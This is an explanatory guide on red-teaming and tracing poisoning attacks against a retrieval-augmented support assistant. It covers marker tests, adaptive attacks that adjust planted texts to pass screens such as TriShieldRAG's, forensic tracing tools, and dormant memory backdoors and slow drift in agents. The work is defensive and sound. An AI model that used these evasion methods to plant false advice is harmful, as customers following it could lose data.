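The invented company now has a text screen, a holding period, a cap on each contributor's passages and a check on draft answers. It guessed most of the limits for these defences, and defences that seem sound in theory can fail badly against a real attacker. The company can test them by attacking a copy of its own assistant with harmless text.

### Setting up the test

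The copy should include the forum software, the ticket system, the nightly job, the index and the assistant, with the same versions and settings as the live ones. Customers can't reach it, and its tools for refunds and account changes aren't connected to anything. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose about 100 questions for which a wrong answer would do the most harm. Some should be about backups, passwords and payments, and some should be ones that customers ask every day. Others should be on subjects with only one or two good passages in the index, where a planted post has little competition.
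2. Write a marker claim for each question. A marker is a false but harmless detail that appears nowhere else, such as an invented menu name. If the assistant sends someone to the "Heron" menu, the name can only have come from the test.
3. Submit the markers through every real write route: a new forum account, an established account and a support ticket. Putting them straight into the index would skip the screening that the company wants to test.
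4. Let the nightly job and the holding period run as usual.
5. Ask each question in several wordings, and log the screen's score, the five retrieved passages and the answer.

Harmless markers are an imperfect substitute for dangerous advice. A model may repeat a wrong menu name more readily than an instruction to delete files, and a screen that looks for risky words may miss the menu name. The company can reduce this problem by putting some markers in posts about risky subjects, such as a wrong button name in the steps for restoring a backup.

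An isolated copy also has no moderators, so the company has to judge their performance from other data. For its own reviewers, it can use the results from the test posts it mixes into their real queue, as long as a flag keeps those posts off the forum and out of the index. Volunteer moderators see a post only once it is on the public forum, so for them the company has to rely on its records of past removals.

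### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share accepted | Planted texts that enter the index, divided by those submitted |
| Share retrieved | Questions for which a planted passage reaches the top five, divided by those with a planted passage in the index |
| Attack success rate | Questions for which the assistant gives the planted answer, divided by all targeted questions |
| Accuracy on clean questions | Correct answers to ordinary questions that nobody has targeted |
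| Honest contributions rejected | Genuine posts that the defences keep out, divided by all genuine posts |
| Time to detection | Time from planting a text until a person or an alarm notices it, along with the share that nobody ever notices |

The company needs to measure the defences' side effects as well as the attack success rate. A screen that rejected every post would reduce that rate to zero, but the assistant could then answer only from the staff articles.

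Suppose the company plants one text per question and tests the same 100 questions through each of three routes:

| Route | Submitted | Indexed | Retrieved | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forum account | 100 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Established forum account | 100 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Ticket summary | 100 | 94 | 40 | 36 |

The screen works for new accounts, but it lets through 70 of the 100 posts from established ones, so the company probably gives account history too much weight.

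Ticket summaries have a different problem. The search finds fewer than half of those in the index, but the assistant repeats 36 of the 40 it receives, or 90%, compared with about 55% for posts from established accounts. This may be because the summaries read like company documentation. The attack success rate is the product of the rates at the three stages:

$$0.94\times0.43\times0.90\approx0.36$$

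If support agents had to confirm each summary and this reduced the share accepted to 20%, the success rate would fall to about 8%, as long as the other two rates stayed the same.

The other measures cover the defences' side effects and how well the alarms work. Suppose that accuracy on clean questions is 84% without the defences and 81% with them, and that the screen rejects 2% of honest posts, or about 20 a day. The company might accept those side effects. If its alarms catch half of the indexed forum markers within two days but none of the ticket markers in a month, it has another reason to fix the ticket route first.

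Results from small samples can be misleading. The assistant repeated five of the nine retrieved posts from new accounts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. Even the 30% rate for established accounts could be anywhere from 22% to 40%. If a test of 100 questions finds no successful attacks, the true rate could still be about 3%.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An assistant can mention a false claim in order to reject it, so searching its answers for the marker overcounts successful attacks. Dahal and Xiong (2026) show how much this matters in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They asked each question with and without planted text, and with and without a defence, so they could compare all four answers.

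In one test, researchers tried an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and checks them against the model's own knowledge, on HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. They first searched the answers for the attacker's phrase. By that count, the defence prevented 20 of the attacker's answers but introduced 20 new ones, leaving the total at 60 out of 100. When they read the answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

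When a language model judged all the answers and counted only those that endorsed the false claim, the attack succeeded on 35 questions without the defence and 11 with it. The defence can look useless or fairly good on the same answers, depending on how they are scored. The judge wasn't fully reliable either. It agreed with human labels on 64 of 95 answers, disagreed on five and was uncertain about 26. The company can search for the marker first, but an employee should read the answers that contain it.

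Comparing all four conditions can also show that a defence does harm. When Dahal and Xiong simply told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, the judged attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 35% to 61%. They couldn't tell whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of ordinary answers, because the judge was uncertain about 147 of the 200 answers TrustRAG gave on HotpotQA without an attack.

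### TriShieldRAG and the attacker who adapts

TriShieldRAG is a useful case because its own developers showed how it fails. Mohanty and colleagues designed it so that planted text would have to get past three layers:

- The first layer screens each document before it enters the index. It scores the text for repetitive wording, for patterns typical of planted text, and for how far its embedding is from the rest of the store. It blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more.
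- The second layer gives each retrieved passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
- The third layer gives the remaining passages to three models from different companies: Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. If at least two agree, the system uses their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes one more vote.

The trust score for a passage *d* is

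$$\text{trust}(d)=0.45\,\text{prov}(d)+0.35\,c(d)+0.20\,\text{rel}(d)$$

where *prov* is a rating of the source, *c* measures how many of the passage's words also appear in the other retrieved passages, and *rel* is the search engine's relevance score. Relevance has the smallest weight because it is what an attacker can most easily raise.

The researchers tested the system on all 2,681,468 passages of the Natural Questions collection. They used 100 questions and the five false texts per question published with *PoisonedRAG*. For each question, the search returned five passages. They ran this test four times and a similar one on HotpotQA three times.

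| Questions | Planted documents | Success without a defence | Success with TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adjusted to the screen | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adjusted to the screen | 86% | 85% |

The defence looks excellent against the original documents, but the Natural Questions results barely test two of its three layers, because the first layer blocked planted text for 99 of the 100 questions. That blocking depended entirely on one indicator, which gave every planted document a score of exactly 0.500, only just enough to block it.

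The researchers then acted as an attacker who knows about the screen and adjusts the documents to pass it. They kept the same false claims and needed no access to the search. All 500 adjusted documents passed the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with all three layers running, compared with 56% without any defence.

This doesn't show that TriShieldRAG generally makes things worse, because the difference on HotpotQA was one point in the other direction. Without a defence, adjusting the documents also lowered their success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%. If an attacker always uses the more effective version, installing TriShieldRAG would therefore reduce the success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. That is some protection on the first collection and very little on the second, and far less than the fall to 1% suggests.

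#### Why the layers failed together

The second and third layers both judge the retrieved passages as a group, so if most of the group is planted, both can fail at once. Texts written to support the same false claim share many words, which gives them high consistency scores. The three models come from different companies, but they read the same passages, so they are likely to make the same mistake. RobustRAG avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately.

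The researchers measured the effect by choosing how many of the five passages were planted, using documents that had already passed the screen:

| Planted passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the models | Questions for which the system dropped a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
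| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement among the models was highest, at 0.96, when the attack succeeded 99% of the time. It was almost as high with no planted text, so an operator who monitored agreement to detect attacks would notice nothing. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

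The second vote can remove genuine passages even without an attack. The system dropped one for 11 of the 100 questions, because the three models often phrased the same fact differently and the software treated this as disagreement. Mohanty and colleagues also blame this step for the 62% result, because it removes the least trusted passage, which by then is often the genuine one. The table supports this explanation only weakly, since the system never dropped a genuine passage when three or more false ones were planted.

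The defence failed even though the test gave it information that a real operator wouldn't have. The planted documents carried a source tag that identified them as poisoned, which gave unlabelled genuine passages an advantage of 0.18 in the trust score.

#### How much planted text the second layer tolerates

Mohanty and colleagues predicted that the consistency score would favour genuine passages as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were planted. In their measurements, the score started to favour planted passages when the planted share reached 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO.

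The prediction was wrong because it was based on the number of passages, while the score is based on the number of words. Planted texts about one claim can share so much vocabulary that they dominate the pool of words even as a minority of the passages. MS MARCO differs because its genuine passages are short web snippets full of stock phrases, and the snippets resemble each other more than the planted texts do.

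The researchers also tried to predict the threshold with a formula based on the average word overlap within each group. Before measuring MS MARCO, they predicted a value below 0.214. The measured value was 0.558, so they withdrew the formula. An operator therefore has to measure the threshold on its own store. At the invented company, the threshold could easily differ between forum posts, which vary a lot, and ticket summaries, which all come from the same program.

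With five passages, one planted passage has a share of 0.2, which is close to the threshold on two of the collections. A fast but less exact search can raise this share by missing genuine passages. The researchers calculate that at their fastest setting, which found only 72% of the passages an exact search would return, one planted passage has an effective share of about 0.26.

### Running an adaptive test

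The company should give the design of its defences to someone who didn't build them, perhaps an engineer from another team, and let that person spend a few days trying to get markers through. The tester should see which texts failed and be able to try again, as a patient attacker would.

An adapted text counts as a success only if it gets past the defence, the search still finds it, and the false claim is still intact. Mohanty and colleagues first scored every adapted text with the real screen, and their software stopped the test if any failed. Without such a check, a poor result for the attacker may only mean that the text was badly adapted.

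*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three versions of an attack adapted to evade its defence, and none outperformed the ordinary attack on 72 questions about building rules. However, one version could produce planted text for only 32 of them. In a second round with a single layer of the defence switched on, only one of the three versions faced the layer it was designed to evade. The result is encouraging, but the attacks may have been too weak to show much about the defence.

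Many researchers test their defences against adaptive attackers. Jin and colleagues did so with CleanBase, which checks for groups of similar documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey on protecting RAG systems, covers 47 studies of poisoning, injection and provenance, and 45% of them document an adaptive attack among the ways their defence can fail.

The company should save the texts from its adaptive test and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the search or a threshold. It should also keep the log for each layer. With only the success rate, all three of TriShieldRAG's layers would have seemed to work, although a single indicator provided all the protection.

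### The 2025 benchmark and later findings

Most papers test their own defence on their own questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 published attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular wrong answer, three to make the assistant refuse to answer, and three to make it refuse whenever a trigger phrase appears. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 questions for each type of attack, using five retrieved passages per question.

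The table shows the range across the seven attacks that aim for a wrong answer, on Natural Questions.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 60–96% | 0–27% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds surprising | 50–98% | 0–34% |
| Norm filter | Removes text whose embedding has an unusual length | 50–97% | 0–34% |
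| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of the passages | 36–62% | 37–57% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model combine the passages with its own knowledge | 33–69% | 23–48% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 23–31% | 39–46% |
| TrustRAG | Filters passages by clustering and the model's own knowledge | 3–6% | 68–72% |

The two filters had almost no effect. Scepticism helped much more against attacks that cause refusals than against those that cause false answers. With InstructRAG, the three simpler refusal attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time.

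The benchmark also shows how much an attack's success depends on the number of passages that contain the correct answer. The researchers added more of these passages to each collection. On Natural Questions without a defence, the success rate of the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. The rate for the most persistent attack, a version of CorruptRAG that presents the correct answer as out of date, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. The invented company could apply this by having staff write several passages on each high-risk subject.

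Later work suggests that the defences are weaker than the table indicates. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes a newer attack that uses a single planted document and succeeded against InstructRAG 50–75% of the time, depending on the questions. The evidence on TrustRAG is mixed. Dahal and Xiong also found that it allowed fewer endorsed false answers than the other defences they compared, but it barely helped in Yu and colleagues' tests. It also relies mostly on what the model learned in training.

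The benchmark doesn't test the early steps an operator can take, such as account checks or a holding period, so a company can't use its results to judge how well those would work. Five of its seven defences also appear in *DenialRAG*, which treats them as ways to limit the damage once a planted document is in the store.

### How to judge a published figure

Suppose a vendor tells the invented company that its filter stops 99% of planted text. The company needs to know how large the test store was and how many correct passages it held for each question. A tiny store can make an attack look more effective than it is, as with the small collections used to test *ToxicRAG*, while a store with many correct passages can make any defence look good. The company also needs to know which model was used in the test, because a result with GPT-4o-mini or an 8-billion-parameter Llama may not hold for its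 own model.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for unusual gaps between the search scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, it caught none of 96, presumably because the planted passages all had similar scores. CleanBase, by contrast, misses texts planted singly. The company should ask for results with one planted passage and with several.

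A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences, including those of TriShieldRAG and the 2025 benchmark. Twelve of them included no false alarm rate for the setting at which the defence would run. If the vendor's filter catches 99% of malicious posts but flags 5% of honest ones, the invented company would have to review about 50 honest posts a day to find five malicious ones.

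Some evaluations report AUROC instead, the probability that a detector rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. This measures how well the detector ranks texts, but an operator has to pick a threshold and block everything above it. Kumar and Sahaym changed the superficial form of some planted medical texts but kept the false claims. Their own detector still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its operating threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted texts. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the misses to 32.1%, so the choice of threshold caused part of the failure.

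They also found that many test texts share a feature that makes them easy to detect. When they removed it from the texts published with *PoisonedRAG*, 93% of the texts still reached the search results for their question. They also rebuilt RAGuard, a published filter, and the share of texts it missed rose from 19% to 76% after the change. These tests used only 40 questions per collection, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large enough to take seriously.

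The company should therefore ask whether the vendor tested the filter against an attacker who knew how it worked and could change the text in response. Testing against the *PoisonedRAG* texts isn't enough, because they have been public for years and a filter can easily end up tuned to their quirks. If the vendor has no results from such a test, the company can request a trial on its isolated copy, using its own forum posts and a tester who has read the product's documentation.

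## Tracing and removing planted content

Suppose a false fix gets past all of the invented company's defences. A forum post from an established account claims that PDF export stops hanging once the user tidies up an old projects folder. The nightly job indexes the post early on Monday. The folder holds users' backups, but the wording sounds harmless, so the check on draft answers misses it. On Thursday morning, a customer complains that she followed the assistant's advice and lost her backups.

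The company's response has seven steps:

1. Confirm that the answer was wrong.
2. Find the passages that led to it.
3. Suspend those passages, so that the search skips them.
4. Check everything else from the same contributor or route.
5. Remove copies of the claim from summaries, saved answers and assistant memories.
6. Restore a clean index and test it.
7. Tell the customers who received the bad advice.

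If the advice is dangerous, the company can immediately hide all the outside passages used for that answer and work out later which one caused the problem. This removes at most five passages for a few hours.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Most of these steps depend on records that the company must already have been keeping on Monday.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, time and customer account | Finding the people who received the advice |
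| Passages in the prompt, with their exact text | Tracing the answer to its source |
| Versions of the index, the model and the standing instructions | Reproducing the answer |
| Contributor, route and source of each passage | Finding related text |
| Saved answers reused, and memories read or written | Finding copies |

For each reported answer, *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) relies on a log of the document identifiers, the boundaries of each piece of text, and the exact text in the prompt. The exact text matters because the attacker may later edit the planted post, and the identifier alone would then lead to a harmless version.

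At 2,000 questions a day and five passages per question, the log grows by 10,000 passage references daily. These take up little storage if the company stores each version of a passage only once. Privacy is a bigger concern, because customers put personal details in their questions. The company could delete the text of the questions after a few months and keep the passage identifiers longer.

### Noticing a wrong answer

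Customers often complain only after a wrong answer has done damage, so the company should also look for wrong answers itself. After each nightly update, a program can ask the model a fixed set of important questions and compare the answers with the previous night's. An employee then reads the answers that changed. Models vary their answers by chance, so the program should ask each question several times.

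The company can also count how often each new outside passage goes into a prompt. Suppose customers ask 40 questions a day about PDF export, and the search returns the planted post for 80% of them. The post would go into 32 prompts on Monday, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 20 a day. A post with a correct fix for a common bug would also set it off, but a post that so many customers depend on is worth checking anyway. The alarm would miss a false answer to a question that customers ask only twice a month.

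### Tracing the answer to its passages

The log shows which five passages the model read, but not which of them caused the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which they present as the first tracing system for RAG. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

1. The assistant's own search retrieves the top *k* passages for the question.
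2. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer. Its instructions are to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is true.
3. The program sets aside the passages that the model flagged and searches again without them.
4. It stops once it has *k* passages that the model did not flag.

In the PDF example, the model flags the planted post and clears the other four passages. The next search brings up the passage that used to rank sixth. If the model clears that one too, the program stops. The program searches again because an attacker may have planted a spare that would move into the top five as soon as the company removed the original.

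The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 successful attacks for each combination of three question sets and three attack methods, with five planted texts per question. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged whether each passage was planted. RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of planted texts, and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. A simpler method, asking the assistant which passages it had used, missed 17–33% of the *PoisonedRAG* texts.

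RAGForensics also missed at most 4.7% of planted texts in two adaptive attacks. In one, the planted text included a statement that it led to the correct answer, and in the other it contained both the correct answer and the false one. The researchers varied the number of planted texts only from 5 to 40 per question, but a real attacker may need just one. The method also checks each passage separately, so it might miss a claim that several posts only imply.

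A wrong answer can also come from the model's training. To check, the researchers remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the model still gives the wrong answer, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it, and they add a correct passage to the store instead. For the invented company, that passage would be a staff article. They also say that RAGForensics can't trace attacks meant to cause random wrong answers, because the reported answer gives too little information about its source.

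#### RAGOrigin and other successors

The same research group later found a more serious weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. It missed 54–87% of the planted texts on two question sets. The researchers blame instructions in those texts that misled the model judging them. After the flagged passages were removed, the refusal attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time across five question sets.

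Their new method, RAGOrigin, ranks the store by similarity to the question and gives the answering model one batch of *k* passages at a time. It keeps adding batches until half of them no longer produce the wrong answer. In a simple case, the first five passages reproduce the answer and the next five don't, so the method examines ten. It then gives each passage *u* a responsibility score:

$$\text{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\text{ES}}(u)+\overline{\text{SC}}(u)+\overline{\text{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

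ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a small language model predicts the question given the passage, and GC measures how well it predicts the wrong answer given the passage and the question. The program puts the three measures on a common scale, indicated by the bars, and averages them. It then sorts the scores into two groups and flags the higher one.

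Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut every attack's success rate to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. But the final step always splits the passages into two groups, so it will flag something even if nobody planted anything. The company therefore has to confirm separately that an attack took place.

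*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which looks for the attacker's intended answer inside the planted documents without needing a user's report. In the paper's tests, TRACE detected planted text better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. That would make it useful for monitoring as well as investigating complaints.

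Cui and Liu instead try to find the exact words that caused a wrong answer. Their program hides a suspicious stretch of text, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asks the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, it probably depended on those words. They tested this on two question sets, five types of attack and six models, and report the best balance between finding the planted words and not flagging too much around them. This helps when a long passage contains posts by several people, because the company can keep the honest ones.

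Hiding one passage at a time can fail if two passages make the same false claim, since either is enough to produce the answer. With only five passages, the company can test all 31 ways of hiding one or more of them. This takes 31 model calls, or a few times that if each test is repeated to allow for random variation in the model's answers.

### Suspending a passage, a contributor or a route

A suspended passage disappears from search immediately, but the company keeps its text and history because deleting them would destroy evidence and make a mistake harder to reverse. The company also has to decide how much else to suspend.

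| What to suspend | When | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | The account has a good history and one bad post | Very little |
| One contributor | There is a second bad post, or someone has taken over the account | That person's good answers too |
| One route | Unrelated accounts are planting text, or an access flaw is still open | 60% of the index for the forum, 24% for ticket summaries |

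The company can use dates to narrow what it suspends. If someone stole a ten-year-old account last Friday, its earlier posts are probably fine. Similarly, the company can suspend only the forum posts it indexed after the first known planted one.

For the PDF post, the company should suspend the passage and hold the account's recent posts while an employee reads them. It should also look for accounts that share its device or payment card, and for other new posts about the same folder. Closing the forum route would be an overreaction to a single post, but reasonable if five unrelated accounts had given the same advice, because the company wouldn't know how many more there were.

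#### False reports

An attacker with several accounts can file false reports to attack the index as well as the forum, for example to make the company suspend the genuine PDF fix.

Tracing tools won't prevent this. Zhang and colleagues assume honest reports in both papers, and Cui and Liu exclude malicious feedback. RAGForensics would make a false report look credible. Its judging model does not assess whether the reported answer is true, so it would flag the passages that support the correct fix. Once RAGForensics removed them, the answer would change, and that would look like confirmation of an attack.

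An employee has to test the advice in a reported passage before the company removes it permanently. The company can use the number of reports to decide which passages to check first, but not to decide which are false. If a passage concerns backups, passwords or payments, one plausible report may justify suspending it for a few hours. The company should never suspend a staff article on the basis of user reports alone.

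Letting a system learn automatically from incidents is risky even when the incidents are real. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that wrote its own rule after a genuine attack. The rule kept blocking the attack but also caused a lasting loss of service. Similarly, a moderator who bans every post that mentions the projects folder could remove the replies warning customers not to delete the folder.

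### Copies that survive the deletion

Deleting the forum post removes the version that people can see. By Thursday, the company may have the same claim in several other places:

- The index still holds the text and its embedding, perhaps in several overlapping pieces or in a second database as well.
- Many systems cache answers, meaning that they save the answer to a common question and reuse it. A cached answer can repeat the claim without any search.
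- A customer may have mentioned the advice in a ticket that a program then turned into a help article.
- The assistant may have stored the advice in a customer's memory.

Cached answers are fairly easy to find because the log shows which of them drew on the planted passage. Tracing a help article requires a link from the article to the ticket, and another from the ticket to the chat in which the customer received the advice. If either link is missing, the company has to search for the planted claim instead.

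An exact text search would miss many copies, because programs reword what they store. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory can keep the harmful meaning without the original words. The company should search by meaning, using several wordings of the false fix. This will also turn up posts that warn against the fix, so an employee has to read the results before removing any.

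#### Assistant memories

Memories are harder to clean than articles because each one can affect later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with a short formula:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

*M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, *τ*ₜ is the record of that session, and *U* is the software's update step, such as extracting facts or merging entries. If the false claim entered in session 3, it may have changed every version of the memory since. Deleting one sentence from the current memory could therefore leave other entries that depend on the claim.

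The cleanest repair is to restore the memory as it was after session 2 and rerun the later updates without session 3. But if the assistant repeated the false advice in session 5, rerunning that session would put the claim back. The company then has to leave out those exchanges too, or wipe the memory and lose some of the customer's saved preferences.

In tests of several memory systems, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that they saved planted text in 98% of cases on average. Only two systems fell below 100%, and both rewrite text before saving it. Rewriting sometimes destroyed the attack, but it would also make any surviving copy harder to find. These attacks were designed to reach memory, so an ordinary forum post would probably be saved less often.

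### Effects that appear later

A planted memory may do nothing at first. A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this in 2,614 simulated sequences of steps by AI agents with memory. They examined four types of attack (chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift) and followed each agent's behaviour over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. The Regina researcher described the work in The Conversation, and Stuff republished the account.

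Some attacks looked much like normal behaviour for most of an interaction. Backdoor triggers, which activate on a particular cue, and slow drift, which changes behaviour gradually, could get past evaluations that checked one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The risk didn't always rise steadily. An agent could look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack worked.

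The account explains how such attacks can escape notice, but the sequences were simulated and it includes no success rates or typical delays, so an operator can't use it to decide how many weeks to keep watching. *Hidden in Memory* supports the general point with a similar attack, in which a manipulated document or web page makes an assistant store a false fact about its user. The false fact can stay dormant and resurface in several later conversations.

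One normal answer on Thursday afternoon therefore doesn't prove that the company has removed all the planted content. The company should repeat its tests over several sessions, using accounts with saved memories as well as new ones. It also needs logs that go back far enough to trace an odd answer in December to a document from September.

### Restoring a clean index

If the company knows which passages are bad, it can remove them and their copies and leave the rest of the index alone. Rolling back to an earlier version makes more sense when the company doesn't know what changed, for example after someone stole the key that the nightly job uses. A rollback also restores genuine passages that an attacker overwrote, which deleting planted text can't do.

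A full rollback to Sunday's index would lose three days of useful contributions. The company would have to screen about 3,000 contributions again and add back the good ones. It would also have to repeat every deletion since Sunday, or the assistant would start using posts that moderators or authors had removed. The customer's complaint and the investigation records should stay outside the index so the rollback doesn't erase them.

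Old versions of the knowledge base take up little space. The embeddings for 50,000 passages take about 205 megabytes, at 1,024 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, so 30 nightly versions take about 6 gigabytes plus the text. The company could keep those and one version from each month of the past year, in case somebody planted text long before it had any effect. Old versions also contain posts that people have asked the company to delete, so the company needs a limit on how long it keeps them and a list of deletions to reapply when it restores one.

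Before reopening the route, the company should ask the PDF question in several wordings. It should check the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because the assistant might answer correctly while a planted copy still ranks fourth. Staff should then add the question to the nightly test set. They should also publish the correct fix with a warning about the folder, so the search has something reliable to return.

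### Correcting the affected answers

The company can estimate how many answers the post affected. It was in the index for three days, customers asked 40 relevant questions a day, and the search returned it for 80% of them:

$$3\times40\times0.80=96$$

About 96 answers therefore had the false fix in their prompt. In the company's earlier test, the assistant repeated about 55% of the retrieved posts from established accounts, so roughly 50 customers would have received the bad advice. The company can replace both estimates with actual counts from the log, but it has to add any cached answers that went out without a search.

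A missed copy could do more damage than the original post. Suppose a ticket summary repeats the false fix and stays in the index for another 30 days. In the same test, the search returned 43% of the planted ticket summaries, and the assistant repeated the false advice from 90% of those. At those rates, with 40 questions a day, the search would return the summary more than 500 times, and the assistant would repeat the advice in about 460 answers.

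Following this advice destroys backups, so the company should contact all 96 customers, including those whose answers don't seem to mention the folder. An employee or program checking the answers could miss a reworded version, and an unnecessary email does little harm. If the planted content had only given a wrong menu name, correcting the answer in the chat history would be enough.

The message should quote the bad advice, give the correct fix, and explain how to recover a deleted folder. It should go out before the company finishes cleaning the index, because some customers may still have the folder in their recycle bin. The company can't email visitors who used the assistant without logging in, so it should also put a notice in the assistant and on the original forum thread.
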